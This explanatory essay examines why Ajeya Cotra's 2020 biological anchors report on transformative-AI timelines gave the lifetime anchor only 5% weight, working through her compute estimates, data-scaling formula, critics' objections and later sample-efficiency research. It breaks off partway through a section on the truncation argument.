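# Why the biological anchors report gave the lifetime anchor only small weight

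## The report, its six hypotheses and the 5% weight

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), by Ajeya Cotra, is a draft report on when artificial intelligence might become transformative, meaning that it changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra was then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation whose causes include the risks of advanced AI. The report is usually called "Bio Anchors" because its estimates start from biological quantities, such as the computation a human brain performs in a second. Cotra built six hypotheses about how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system and gave each one a probability. The lifetime anchor, which gives the lowest estimate of the six, starts from the computation one human brain performs while growing up, and Cotra gave it a probability of 5%.

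Cotra told the podcast host Daniel Filan (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, that Open Philanthropy wanted the forecast to help it decide what to fund. A plausible case for transformative AI within 10 to 20 years would justify moving money towards AI risk and making fairly specific bets about which institutions and kinds of model would matter. If there was no plausible case for it within 30 years, slower projects would look better, such as working with high school students. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy had guessed in 2016 that the chance of transformative AI by 2036 was at least 10%, and Cotra wanted to check that guess. The early end of the forecast therefore mattered most to Open Philanthropy, and the lifetime anchor mainly affects the early end.

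Cotra dated the draft July 2020 and marked it as a work in progress that did not represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post releasing it, she described the numbers as "very much in flux" and asked readers not to share the key graphs on social media. The report became influential anyway. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander considers it the landmark AI forecast of the early 2020s, though he also thinks its headline date was about twenty years too late.

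### The question and its two halves

Cotra defined transformative AI (TAI) as software with at least as profound an impact on the world as the Industrial Revolution. She measured that impact by economic growth: TAI would make the world economy grow ten times faster, doubling about every two and a half years instead of every 25. The definition doesn't specify whether the software is one program or many, or whether it has anything like feelings.

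That is hard to forecast directly, so Cotra used a narrower stand-in, a single trained model that would have this effect once many copies were at work. The model could be superhuman at some tasks and have gaps in others. She asked in which year an AI project could first get enough computation to train such a model. She granted that this approach could give a date that was too late or too early, because a collection of specialised models might have the same effect sooner, and a shortage of suitable training data might delay it even after the computation had become affordable.

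The question splits in two, as Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, set out in a 2022 summary:

- How much computation would it take to train a transformative model with the architectures and algorithms of 2020? This is the 2020 training requirement.
- When could someone afford that much? The answer depends on the price of computation, on how much money developers will spend on one training run, and on algorithmic progress, meaning the fall over time in the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance.

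Together, the two halves gave a median date of 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky summarized the results as a more than 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. The six hypotheses and their weights belong to the first half.

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and FLOP/s is the number of FLOP performed per second. Cotra wrote these amounts in scientific shorthand, where 1e24 means a 1 followed by 24 zeros. An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten. Cotra told Filan that her answers to the first question spanned about 22 OOMs, so an error of a factor of two or three in any single figure hardly matters here.

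### One brain from birth to 32

When the report came out in 2020, writers such as Ray Kurzweil had been basing AI forecasts on the brain since the 1990s. They estimated the brain's computing power and asked when a machine of equal power would cost an amount such as $1,000 or $10,000. Their dates for human-level AI tended to fall between 2010 and 2030. Cotra thought these dates too early, because a computer as powerful as a brain is no use until somebody finds the right program to run on it. In machine learning, training is the search for that program, and it can take vastly more computation than running the program once it is found.

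Cotra took her estimate of the brain's speed from a separate study by her colleague Joe Carlsmith. The human brain has roughly 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. Each fires about once a second, and each firing does the work of perhaps one to ten FLOP. That gives a central figure of 1e15 FLOP/s. Processing inside the nerve cells would change the total much only if each cell needed about a thousand times more computation than a synapse, since there are about a thousand times fewer cells than synapses. The estimate could be wrong by a couple of orders of magnitude, and Cotra called it the most important number in the model, since all six hypotheses draw on an estimate of brain computation.

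For the lifetime anchor she supposed that an intelligent person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to get from birth to peak productivity. The rest is one multiplication:

1e15 FLOP/s × 1e9 seconds = 1e24 FLOP

A human upbringing involves about 1e24 FLOP of computation, only ten times the roughly 1e23 FLOP that DeepMind used in 2019 to train AlphaStar to play the strategy game StarCraft II. AlphaStar's training cost around $1 million. If the computation in an upbringing were a good guide to the cost of transformative AI, a large technology company could easily have paid for the training run in 2020.

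The lifetime anchor would be a good guide only if somebody wrote down what Cotra, speaking to Filan, called the baby's development algorithm. Programmers would need to build a learner that picks up from experience what an adult knows, about as fast as a child does.

### The six hypotheses

The evolution anchor is at the opposite end of the range from the lifetime anchor. Cotra calculated it by adding up the computation in all animal brains since the first neurons. Both anchors are direct estimates of total training computation, with no assumption about the model's size.

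The other four hypotheses start from the model's size. Cotra assumed that a transformative model would run on about 1e16 FLOP per subjective second, ten times her figure for the brain. (A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a human does in one second.) She then used trends from existing models to estimate how much training a model of that size would need.

The answer depends heavily on the effective horizon length, which is how much experience, in subjective seconds, it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. A language model's guess at the next word can be scored at once, while a program that plays StarCraft may have to finish a ten-minute game first. In natural selection, the test is whether an animal reproduces, which takes years. Cotra did not know which of these a transformative task would resemble, and called the horizon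 her biggest source of uncertainty. She therefore split the neural network hypothesis into three, with short, medium and long horizons. The genome anchor also assumes a long horizon, but its model has only about as many adjustable parameters as the human genome has bytes, some 750 million.

| Hypothesis | What training TAI would take | Median 2020 requirement | Weight | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
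| Lifetime anchor | Computation on the scale of one brain growing up | 1e28 FLOP | 5% | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized model, with feedback after seconds or minutes | 1e31 FLOP | 20% | 25% |
| Genome anchor | A model with as many parameters as the genome has bytes, with feedback after years | 3e33 FLOP | 10% | 35% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | A brain-sized model, with feedback after hours or days | 3e34 FLOP | 30% | 65% |
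| Neural network, long horizon | A brain-sized model, with feedback after months or years | 1e38 FLOP | 15% | 80% |
| Evolution anchor | Computation on the scale of all animal brains since the first neurons | 1e41 FLOP | 10% | 90% |
| None of these | More than any of the six | No estimate | 10% | 100% |

These weights come from Part 3 of the report, where Cotra argued for them. Epoch AI's summary swaps two of them, with 15% for the short horizon and 20% for the long one.

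### What a weight measures

None of the hypotheses is a single number. Each is a probability distribution over amounts of computation, with the median in the table and a spread of several orders of magnitude around it. Cotra combined them into a weighted mixture. To get the probability that some amount of computation C is enough, take the probability of that under each hypothesis, multiply it by the hypothesis's weight, and add up the results:

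P(C is enough) = Σ (weight of hypothesis *i*) × P(C is enough, given hypothesis *i*)

At C = 1e28 FLOP, the median under the lifetime anchor, the chance that C is enough is one half, so the anchor adds 0.05 × 0.5, or 2.5 percentage points, to the total probability. The short-horizon hypothesis also adds something because its lower tail extends into the same range, so in Cotra's model transformative AI from relatively little compute doesn't depend on the lifetime anchor alone. The 5% is the weight on the lifetime anchor as a whole, not the probability that 1e24 FLOP would be enough, which Cotra thought far less likely.

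Each weight is the probability that a given distribution describes the *minimum* amount of computation needed, so raising one weight means lowering others. If a lifetime-sized run and an evolution-sized run would both work, the lifetime anchor is the correct one. Cotra also read the hypotheses broadly, so any successful training run squarely within the lifetime anchor's range would confirm it, even if the model learned nothing like the way a child does.

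She set the weights partly from the top down. She first put about 90% on the evolution anchor's estimate of compute, or less, being enough, and then about 80% on the long-horizon hypothesis's estimate or less. She chose the weights for the four hypotheses requiring the least compute one at a time, including the 5% for the lifetime anchor. The long-horizon and evolution hypotheses got what was left over.

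All of this is conditional on 2020 methods. Cotra was asking what researchers could do with that year's architectures and algorithms and roughly two to five years of work on the problem. A new design they came up with in that time would count, but discoveries that take decades would not, because the second half of the model covers those as algorithmic progress. So somebody could be confident that machines will one day learn with as little computation as children do and still find 5% about right, or even generous, for 2020 methods.

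Later progress lowers the requirement under every hypothesis in Cotra's model, but she told Filan that she gave those with the lowest requirements less room to improve because she assumed they were already closer to the best achievable.

### From 1e24 FLOP to 5%

Cotra started with the anchor figure of 1e24 FLOP and moved the median up a thousandfold, to 1e27, mainly because existing models needed far more experience than a person gets. She then truncated the distribution, removing probability from amounts of computation that companies could already afford, because one of them would probably have built the system by now if that much were enough. This removed about 30% of the lifetime distribution and raised its median to the 1e28 in the table.

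Cotra set the weights last, by judgement, and described this to Filan as the "most subjective and fraught part of the exercise". Most of the criticism she had received by then was about the weights. Some critics thought the lifetime anchor would turn out to be right, while others thought nothing using much less computation than evolution would work. She had begun by giving all the hypotheses equal weight to see what came out. Then she marked down the genome anchor and, above all, the lifetime anchor, which she thought would need "a real break from how machine learning works", with little time left for one. The arguments of people who expected such a break did not persuade her, but she still gave their judgement some weight.

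The report doesn't derive the 5% from a formula, but a rough calculation suggests how much of the markdown was judgement. If the 90% were split evenly, each of the six hypotheses would get 15%. Subtracting what truncation removed, about 30% of the lifetime anchor and 10% of the short-horizon hypothesis, and scaling the total back up to 90% leaves the lifetime anchor with about 11%. Reaching 5% takes a further cut of about half, which Cotra based on the evidence about how much experience machines need to learn.

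## Why the report expected machines to need far more computation than a child

Cotra raised the lifetime anchor's estimate from 1e24 FLOP because of evidence about how much experience machines need, and then used the same evidence to reduce the anchor's weight.

### The thousandfold shift

Cotra doubted that a child's computation was the right comparison for a training run, but she assumed it was in order to build the distribution. On that assumption, the learning methods of 2020 are about as efficient as a child's, up to some constant factor, which she had to guess. The factor of ten she had used for model size seemed too small to her.

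The report expected this mostly because machines needed far more data than a child. OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Cotra calculated that a person reading at normal speed would need about 100 billion seconds to read them, or roughly 100 lifetimes of 32 years. OpenAI Five, a system that plays the team game Dota 2, had about 200 lifetimes of practice, and AlphaStar had about 10,000. A LessWrong post, *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026), gives AlphaStar only 13,300 years of play against itself, or about 400 lifetimes. None of these systems was close to transformative, and Cotra saw no reason to think the need for data would fall much as systems approached that level.

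Training on more experience than a child gets doesn't always take more computation, though. By Cotra's figures, AlphaStar got its 10,000 lifetimes of experience with a tenth of the computation in one human upbringing, because each second of play took only about 1e10 FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of what a brain does in a second. That much experience requires a prohibitive amount of computation only when the model is large.

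Cotra also gave model size as a reason. A larger model needs more computation for every second of experience, and in existing neural networks it also needs more experience. She estimated that training a model ten times larger would take about a hundred times more computation. This fits the lifetime anchor rather badly, because if a machine learned as efficiently as a child, a version ten times larger would still need one lifetime of experience, and so only ten times more computation. The other factor of ten comes from a trend in neural networks that can't hold if the anchor is right.

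She also drew on a survey by Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised her on the report, that compared human technologies with their natural counterparts. The human technologies tended to use 1 to 3 OOM more energy to run and 3 to 5 OOM more energy to manufacture. Cotra thought the brain's speed was more like the energy needed to run something natural, while the computation in a whole upbringing was more like the energy needed to make it. That would put the shift at 3 to 5 OOM. The analogy is loose and the survey was quick, so this is weak evidence. Her remaining reason was that babies may be born with useful knowledge from evolution, which a model would have to get some other way.

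Based on these considerations, Cotra "somewhat arbitrarily" chose a median 3 orders of magnitude above the anchor, or 1e27 FLOP. She gave the distribution a standard deviation of about 5 orders of magnitude and a longer tail on the high side.

Three orders of magnitude is a fair reading of Cotra's evidence, though 2 or 4 would have been about as defensible. GPT-3 and OpenAI Five suggest a little over 2, AlphaStar suggests 4 by her figures, and the manufacturing comparison suggests anything from 3 to 5.

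### The conflict with the data formula

Even after the shift, the lifetime anchor disagrees badly with the formula that Cotra used for the neural network hypotheses:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^0.8

F is the computation the model performs per subjective second, P is its number of parameters, and H is the effective horizon length in subjective seconds. K × P^0.8 is the number of data points, each one horizon long. Cotra fitted this term to existing models, with K at about 1,700. The exponent of 0.8 means a model with twice the parameters needs about 1.7 times the data.

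Take a brain-scale model first, with F at 1e16 and P at 3e14, which are Cotra's central guesses for a transformative neural network. Give it the easiest possible feedback, with H at one second:

P^0.8 ≈ 3.8e11

1,700 × 3.8e11 ≈ 6.5e14 data points of one second each

1e16 × 6.5e14 ≈ 6e30 FLOP

That is about six million times the computation in a human upbringing, because the model needs 650,000 lifetimes of experience and each second of it takes ten times the computation a brain does in a second. The shift to 1e27 accounts for a factor of 1,000 and leaves a factor of about 6,000 unexplained. Cotra pointed out this mismatch herself and noted that it would remain even if the horizon were shorter than a second.

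For a small model with F and P both at 1e12, P^0.8 is about 4e9, the number of data points is about 6.8e12, and the total is roughly 7e24 FLOP. This model still needs 6,800 lifetimes of experience, but it uses only a thousandth as much computation per second as a brain, so the whole run takes about seven times the computation of one upbringing. The table adds a few similar cases from the same formula.

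| Model | FLOP per subjective second (F) | Parameters (P) | Horizon (H) | Lifetimes of experience | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-scale | 1e16 | 3e14 | 1 second | 650,000 | 6e30 |
| Small | 1e12 | 1e12 | 1 second | 6,800 | 7e24 |
| Small | 1e12 | 1e12 | 10 seconds | 68,000 | 7e25 |
| Very small | 1e11 | 1e11 | 1 second | 1,100 | 1e23 |
| Very small | 1e11 | 1e11 | 10 seconds | 11,000 | 1e24 |

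The formula allows training runs in the lifetime anchor's range if the model is much smaller than a brain. With a one-second horizon, 1e27 FLOP is enough to train a model with F and P both at about 1.6e13, where F is roughly a sixtieth of the brain's computation per second.

Cotra raised the lifetime anchor's estimate because machines need so much data, then cut its weight for the same reason. The formula also helps show why this need not count the same evidence twice. The higher estimate allows for only a thousandfold inefficiency, while the trend for brain-scale models implies a factor of millions, and the lower weight can be read as covering the difference. Both steps rely on neural-network trends, though, so a reader who thinks those trends are irrelevant to the question has grounds to undo both.

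The formula is uncertain because it has to be extrapolated a long way, from GPT-3's 175 billion parameters to a brain-scale model with about 1,700 times more. The horizon term is even less certain. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, a later critique, concludes that it is quite hard to use the idea to predict training compute quantitatively, though it may still be useful qualitatively. Setting H to one second, as here, avoids most of this problem, and any longer horizon would widen the gap between the machine and the child.

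### Two ways the anchor could still be right

Cotra could see two ways for the lifetime anchor to come true with 2020 methods, and she thought neither was likely.

One possibility was that a small model, with feedback every 1 to 10 seconds, would be enough. Cotra had in mind a model running on 1e11 or 1e12 FLOP per subjective second, as in the lower rows of the table. By her count of synapses, a mouse's brain performs about 1e12 FLOP/s. Human designers would therefore have to build a transformative system that ran on no more computation than a mouse's brain, which is a thousandth or a ten-thousandth of what natural selection used for a person. She called this "quite unlikely", since human technology in other fields usually does worse than nature.

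She was less sure about the short feedback, which she called only "somewhat unlikely". Her doubt came from thinking that a transformative model would have to either stand in for workers of almost any kind, who have to pick up new skills on the job, or do the hardest parts of scientific research with little human help. In both cases it would meet things its training data didn't cover, and she thought it would have to learn them about as efficiently as a person does.

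Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, makes the same kind of small correction to the parameters after every example, while a person can reason about what an example implies and change their mind accordingly. Researchers had used SGD for decades without much improvement in its sample efficiency, which is how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given skill. Cotra therefore expected researchers to need meta-learning, in which they would use SGD to search for a model that has its own, better way of learning. Testing whether a model is a good learner takes as long as learning something does, which makes the horizon long.

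Her example was a model that masters an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person. She assumed a horizon of one hour and a model somewhere between a bee and a mouse in size, with 3e9 parameters and 1e11 FLOP per subjective second. The formula gives 2e25 FLOP, which would cost about $200 million at her 2020 price, and she thought that explained why nobody had done it. Training this model, which is smaller than a mouse's brain and learns only video games, would take twenty times the computation of a human upbringing.

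Cotra also listed ways to avoid training over long horizons, which is presumably why this was the milder doubt. Human overseers can immediately reward behaviour whose benefits come much later, as parents do with homework and brushing teeth. A model can also learn to imitate experts, or to carry out short steps of reasoning that add up to a long argument.

The lifetime anchor could also prove correct if a large model, with perhaps 1e15 parameters, needed vastly less data than the trend implied. This is closer to what people imagine when they think of a machine that learns like a child. At 1e16 FLOP per subjective second, 1e27 FLOP covers 100 lifetimes of experience, whereas the formula gives 650,000 in the brain-scale case. Somebody would also have to find the improvement within Cotra's window of roughly two to five years, and she knew of no plausible path to it.

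### Byrnes's case for a smaller shift, or none

Steven Byrnes (2021), in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, took up the idea of an efficient learner and argued that most of Cotra's reasons don't apply to it. Byrnes, who writes about the safety of brain-like AI, began with four assumptions:

- Human intelligence has a "secret sauce", and it looks like a learning algorithm.
- That algorithm is fundamentally different from deep neural networks, and not just a new arrangement of them.
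- People could understand it, but nobody knows yet how it works.
- Researchers will eventually work it out, and transformative AI will follow.

He said he didn't exactly believe these assumptions but adopted them for the sake of argument, and he remarked that Cotra had more or less explicitly rejected them. Given the assumptions, he thought it plausible, meaning a chance of more than 25%, that training such a system would cost less than $10 million.

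The conflict with the data formula disappears if the machine learns by a fundamentally different algorithm. Cotra fitted the formula to neural networks, and there is no reason to expect such an algorithm to follow the same trend. A brain-like learner would presumably need about as much experience as a brain. This argument seems right, though limited, and the brain is evidence that such learning is possible.

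Byrnes's argument gives limited support for putting more weight on the lifetime anchor, because he and Cotra had different timeframes in mind. Byrnes assumed that researchers will eventually find the algorithm, while Cotra was asking about 2020 methods plus a few years of work. Byrnes also guessed that it would take another three to six years to get from a first rough program to fast, well-tested tools for training at industrial scale. That alone would fill Cotra's window, so researchers would have had to find the algorithm almost immediately. A commenter on Byrnes's post could imagine biology supporting the claim that the brain's algorithm is different, but saw no reason to expect that people could understand it or would find it before some other route worked. Byrnes replied that he was only arguing that his conclusion followed from his assumptions.

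His next objection was that the shift counts human inefficiency twice. Carlsmith's estimate of 1e15 FLOP/s had already translated the work of nerve cells into the arithmetic of computer chips, so any clumsiness in the translation is in the number. Byrnes illustrated this with electricity. On the hardware figures he used, a computer performing 1e15 FLOP/s would draw about 200 kilowatts, against 20 watts for a brain, which makes it 10,000 times less efficient. It would be silly to multiply the 200 kilowatts by another thousand on the grounds that human artifacts are generally a thousand times worse than natural ones. He thought Cotra had done something similar with her manufacturing comparison. (Another commenter pointed out that a single Nvidia A100 chip performs over 1e15 simple operations per second on 250 watts, which cuts the factor from 10,000 to about ten. Byrnes added a note to the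 post. The logic of the example is the same either way.)

The double-counting objection holds if programmers copy the brain's algorithm, because 1e24 FLOP is then enough by construction and an extra penalty for human engineering makes no sense. But Cotra's factor was mostly meant for people who don't have the brain's algorithm and have to use a worse one. Carlsmith was estimating how much computation a brain performs, and his figure doesn't account for the fact that GPT-3 was trained on 100 lifetimes' worth of text. So the objection weakens the analogy with manufacturing but not the evidence about data, unless we also assume that the new algorithm needs no more data than a person.

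Byrnes went further and argued that the factor should be well below 1, at least once engineers had spent a few years on the obvious improvements. He reasoned that running the brain's algorithm directly should take less computation than simulating the nerve cells that run it. A laptop multiplies two numbers in nanoseconds, but would take vastly longer if it had to simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator doing the same calculation. Byrnes also gave a biological example. A simple circuit that produces a steady rhythm might use 30 nerve cells to send a wave of activity round and round, and a programmer can replace all 30 with one line of code that computes a sine wave.

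This is probably right for circuits whose function can be written in a line of code, but nobody knows how much of the brain is like that. The 1e15 figure already assumes only a few operations for each signal that crosses a synapse, so a large reduction would require leaving out most of the synapses' work. If the synapses mostly store what a person has learned, as the parameters of a neural network do, there may not be much to leave out. Byrnes was guessing too. He said he didn't really know how many operations to count for each signal, and that deferring to Carlsmith's central figure seemed reasonable for the time being.

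Somebody who accepted all of Byrnes's arguments would move the lifetime distribution down to 1e24 FLOP or below, and could still leave its weight at 5% if they saw nobody close to finding the algorithm. (He also had an answer to the argument from what companies had already spent, which is that they can't run an algorithm nobody knows.)

### What Chinchilla did to the formula

In March 2022 DeepMind changed the standard view of how much data a neural network should be trained on. Its researchers trained more than 400 language models, with between 70 million and over 16 billion parameters, to find the best way to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger model and more data. They found that a model with twice the parameters should get twice the data. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, using the same amount of computation as their earlier model Gopher,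 which had 280 billion. Chinchilla was trained on four times as much data and did better on a wide range of tasks.

In Cotra's formula, this means replacing P^0.8 with a term proportional to P. The AI researcher Jacob Hilton calculated in a comment on nostalgebraist's *[Link] Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that if transformative models are 100,000 times larger than current ones, they will need ten times more computation than the report estimated. If the calculation starts instead from a model of GPT-3's size, the estimate for the brain-scale case above rises about fourfold, to nearly 3e31 FLOP, and the small model's 7e24 rises by less than half.

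The blogger nostalgebraist pointed out that, oddly, Chinchilla pushes back the date of transformative AI in Cotra's model, even though it showed how to get better models for the same money and so ought to bring that date closer. The date moves back because Cotra fixed the number of parameters by comparison with the brain, and a model of that size now needs more data. The blogger also noted that her distribution for the exponent was broad, with substantial probability on 1 or more, so the change was smaller than it first looked.

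The lifetime anchor's estimate doesn't use the formula, so it doesn't change. The gap between it and the brain-scale estimate grows by that factor of four, which makes an efficient large model look a little less likely. In the same discussion, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo instead took the result as a reason to lower the estimate of how many parameters a transformative model needs. A 70-billion-parameter model had just beaten one four times its size, which is some evidence for the small-model route.

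### Whether models have closed the gap since

Developers now use far more data than they did in 2020. Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, estimated that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while developers train the leading models on somewhere between tens and hundreds of trillions. At the reading speed Cotra used, even ten trillion tokens come to more than 3,000 lifetimes, compared with 100 for GPT-3. This doesn't mean that models have become worse at learning, because today's models can also do far more than GPT-3 could. Patel put the leading models at roughly 5 trillion parameters. For a model of that size, Cotra's formula gives about 24 trillion data points, which is within Patel's range and suggests that the formula has held up.

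Raw totals are a poor measure of efficiency, and *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* makes a good case that many of the popular comparisons are unfair. A teenager who learns to drive in a few dozen hours has already spent about 16 years learning how objects move and what other people are likely to do. A neural network that starts from random parameters has to learn all of that as well as how to drive. But Patel argued that even counting all 16 years, the teenager needs 3 to 4 orders of magnitude less data than Waymo or Tesla has used. Sight and hearing don't seem to explain the difference either. Both Patel and Byrnes pointed out that people born blind or deaf miss most of that sensory data and are just as intelligent.

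A cleaner test is to train a language model on roughly what a child hears. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, fitted a statistical model to vocabulary records for 1,841 children between 8 and 36 months old, learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. The model includes an exponent for how fast the odds of knowing a word grow with age. If every exposure to a word counted equally, the exponent would be 1, and doubling a child's age would double the odds. Frank's estimates ranged from 10.6 to 13.3, so doubling a child's age multiplies the odds more than a thousandfold, which means children get better at learning words as they get older. Frank then trained versions of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on up to 24 million words of speech addressed to children, about what a three-year-old has heard, and their exponents stayed close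 to 1.

One would expect this if Cotra was right about SGD, which learns from the millionth example in much the same way as from the first. But Frank's models were small and old, and the vocabulary records came from checklists that parents filled in. He also noted that language models can develop some ability to learn from examples in their input, though typically only after training on vastly more data than a child gets.

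Feng, Tan and Frank (2026), in *Baby Scale*, trained small models on transcripts of what individual children heard at home in 20 English-speaking families. On a test where the model picks the grammatical sentence from a pair, a version of GPT-2 scored 55% on average after training on one family's transcripts and 67% after training on all of them. On a test of basic knowledge about the world, it stayed at 50%, which is chance. The pooled transcripts came to only 2.8 million tokens, much less than most three-year-olds have heard, so the models were at a disadvantage. But models trained on more text still fall behind children. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) covers tests of binding, the rules for which noun a word like "himself" can refer to. Models trained on 10 million words beat chance, as four-year-olds do. With 100 million words, they level off at about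 75%, while children reach 90% by the age of six.

Researchers have managed to train models on less data by using more computation. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied how well models could perform with a fixed amount of text and no limit on computation. They made repeated passes over the text, used stronger safeguards against memorising it, and averaged the predictions of several large models. In the limit, this matched their baseline with 5.17 times less data. qlabs.sh's *NanoGPT Slowrun* (March 2026) reported that a group of models with 18 billion parameters in total, trained on 100 million tokens, did as well as a standard model would with a billion tokens.

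These gains don't help the lifetime anchor much, because the anchor is about computation. A learner that needs a tenth of the data but spends more than ten times the computation on each token uses more computation in total. Kim and colleagues deliberately put no limit on computation, and a group of models with 18 billion parameters in total uses a very large amount of it to learn from 100 million tokens. The LessWrong post treats most of the gap as an artefact of bad comparisons, but still concludes that most of the plausible ways of closing the rest would take *more* total computation than the leading systems use now.

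If Patel's argument is right, larger models won't close the gap by themselves either. In the equation that the Chinchilla researchers fitted, a model's prediction error includes one part that shrinks with more parameters and another that shrinks with more data, and the two add together. In a well-balanced model they are of similar size, so if an infinitely large model removed the first part, the second could roughly double without increasing the total error. Because the second part shrinks so slowly as data is added, letting it double would reduce the data needed by a factor of about ten, whereas people learn from at least thousands of times less data than models do.

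Replying to the LessWrong post, Byrnes granted that it was coherent to see brains as enormous language models that learn efficiently because they have 100 trillion parameters, but he didn't believe it, because brains differ from such models in too many other ways. He also thought the driving example was still sound despite the objection about prior experience. He argued that no existing general-purpose algorithm can watch videos, read and explore virtual worlds for the equivalent of 18 years and then learn to drive in 30 hours, and that if one could, somebody would surely have used it. The post's author was more hopeful about known methods. They gave a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing game-playing system could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving experience, though it would need over a thousand times more memory than the computer in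 a Tesla.

Cotra's window of two to five years ended in 2025, and nobody had produced a large model that learns from anywhere near as little data as a person gets in a lifetime. She was therefore right about the efficient-learner route. This isn't evidence against a small model with short feedback, which can use data very inefficiently as long as each second of it takes little computation.

Her doubts about that route depended on the assumption that a transformative model must learn as efficiently as a person, which now looks less certain. Patel pointed out that a company can spread the cost of wasteful training over billions of uses, which no human student could do, and that developers already earn a great deal by training models directly on common office tasks. Long tasks do make training more expensive. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier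 Models* explains that a model learning by trial and error may have to produce thousands or even millions of tokens before it gets a single bit of feedback, whereas a model predicting text gets feedback on every token. Developers have gone ahead with trial-and-error training anyway. Forethought, a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, predicts in *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* that the first systems to match people at AI research will still be worse at learning from little data.

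## The argument that companies would already have built it

Cotra's other main reason for doubting the lifetime anchor was economic. If training a transformative model took as little computation as the hypothesis implies, some company would probably have trained one by 2020, and none had.

### The steps and the prices

Cotra's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Even after the thousandfold shift, the lifetime distribution puts substantial probability on a training run no larger than AlphaStar's, the largest of 2019 at about 1e23 FLOP and $1 million.
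2. It puts a large probability on $30 million to $1 billion having been enough.
3. Many companies could have afforded that, and would have paid it if they expected a transformative model at the end.
4. No company had a transformative model in 2020, or even one with a massive economic impact.
5. The hypothesis therefore deserves less credence than it would have had otherwise.

At Cotra's prices, about 1e17 FLOP per dollar, a training run the size of one human upbringing (1e24 FLOP) would have cost $10 million. A run at the median of the shifted distribution (1e27 FLOP) would have cost $10 billion. That is a lot for one training run, but the largest technology companies each had around $100 billion in cash. Cotra told Filan that even a billion dollars is "something that a lot of people have lying around".

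### How truncation works

Cotra turned the argument into a rule and applied it to all six distributions. She described the rule as a loose approximation to a Bayesian update, which multiplies the probability of each possibility by how likely the evidence would be if it were true, then rescales the results to sum to 1.

The rule removes all the probability below 1e23 FLOP and none of the probability above 1e27. In between, the share that survives rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the computation C:

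share kept = (log10 C − 23) / 4

| Training run | Price in 2020 | For comparison | Share removed | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e23 FLOP | $1 million | AlphaStar | 100% | 0% |
| 1e24 FLOP | $10 million | One human upbringing | 75% | 25% |
| 1e25 FLOP | $100 million | A hundred AlphaStars | 50% | 50% |
| 1e26 FLOP | $1 billion | A thousand AlphaStars | 25% | 75% |
| 1e27 FLOP | $10 billion | Median of the lifetime anchor before truncation | 0% | 100% |

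The removed shares can naturally be read as probabilities, although Cotra doesn't spell this out. If this is a Bayesian update on the absence of transformative AI, the share removed at a given price is the probability that a company would have built it by 2020 if that price had been enough. So she was in effect claiming a 75% chance that somebody would have built it if $10 million had been enough, and a 50% chance if it had taken $100 million. The argument depends mostly on whether those probabilities are reasonable.

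Cotra gave Filan a slightly different version of the rule. She thought it very unlikely that $1 million was enough to build transformative AI and nobody had done it, but she was indifferent at $30 billion, and she drew a log-linear slope between the two. At her prices, $30 billion buys 3e27 FLOP, so this version extends a little further than the one in the report.

### Reproducing the 30%

Truncation removed about 30% of the lifetime distribution, about 10% of the short-horizon one and less than 5% of each of the others. A normal curve on the logarithm of the computation roughly reproduces the lifetime figure if it has that anchor's median of 1e27 FLOP and standard deviation of 5 orders of magnitude, without the longer tail that Cotra added on the high side.

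AlphaStar's 1e23 is 4 orders of magnitude below the median, or 0.8 standard deviations, and a normal curve has 21.2% of its probability further down than that. All of it goes. The rest of the loss comes from the sloping part of the rule:

| Training FLOP | Probability before | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1e23 | 21.2% | 21.2% | 0% |
| 1e23 to 1e24 | 6.2% | 5.4% | 0.8% |
| 1e24 to 1e25 | 7.0% | 4.4% | 2.7% |
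| 1e25 to 1e26 | 7.6% | 2.8% | 4.8% |
| 1e26 to 1e27 | 7.9% | 1.0% | 6.9% |
| Above 1e27 | 50.0% | 0% | 50.0% |
| Total | 100% | 34.8% | 65.2% |

The symmetric curve loses about 35%, compared with 30% in the report. Ending the slope at $30 billion, as Cotra did when she spoke to Filan, only raises the loss to 37%. The symmetric curve loses more than hers mainly because its lower tail is too fat. It puts 8% on less than 1e20 FLOP being enough, which would mean somebody could have trained a transformative model for under $1,000. Moving the same curve up to the short-horizon median of 1e31 reduces the loss to 12%, close to the report's 10%.

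The symmetric curve matches the median less well. After truncation, its median is about 2e29 FLOP, while the lifetime anchor's is 1e28, so Cotra's distribution must have more of its probability just above 1e27. The curve is good enough for checking the size of the loss, but the exact percentages calculated from it are only illustrative.

Three-fifths of the loss comes from below 1e23, where removal is easiest to justify. Epoch AI singled this out in its summary, noting that the anchor implied a very substantial probability that computation on AlphaStar's scale would be enough, when apparently it wasn't.

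### A factor of 1.4, not 2

If a hypothesis gave 30% probability to something that didn't happen, it should lose 30% of its weight relative to a hypothesis that gave it none. Cotra's graphs don't show this loss because her plotting software rescaled each curve to a total of 1, which only made the lifetime curve narrower and taller. She said she would account for the loss when setting the weights.

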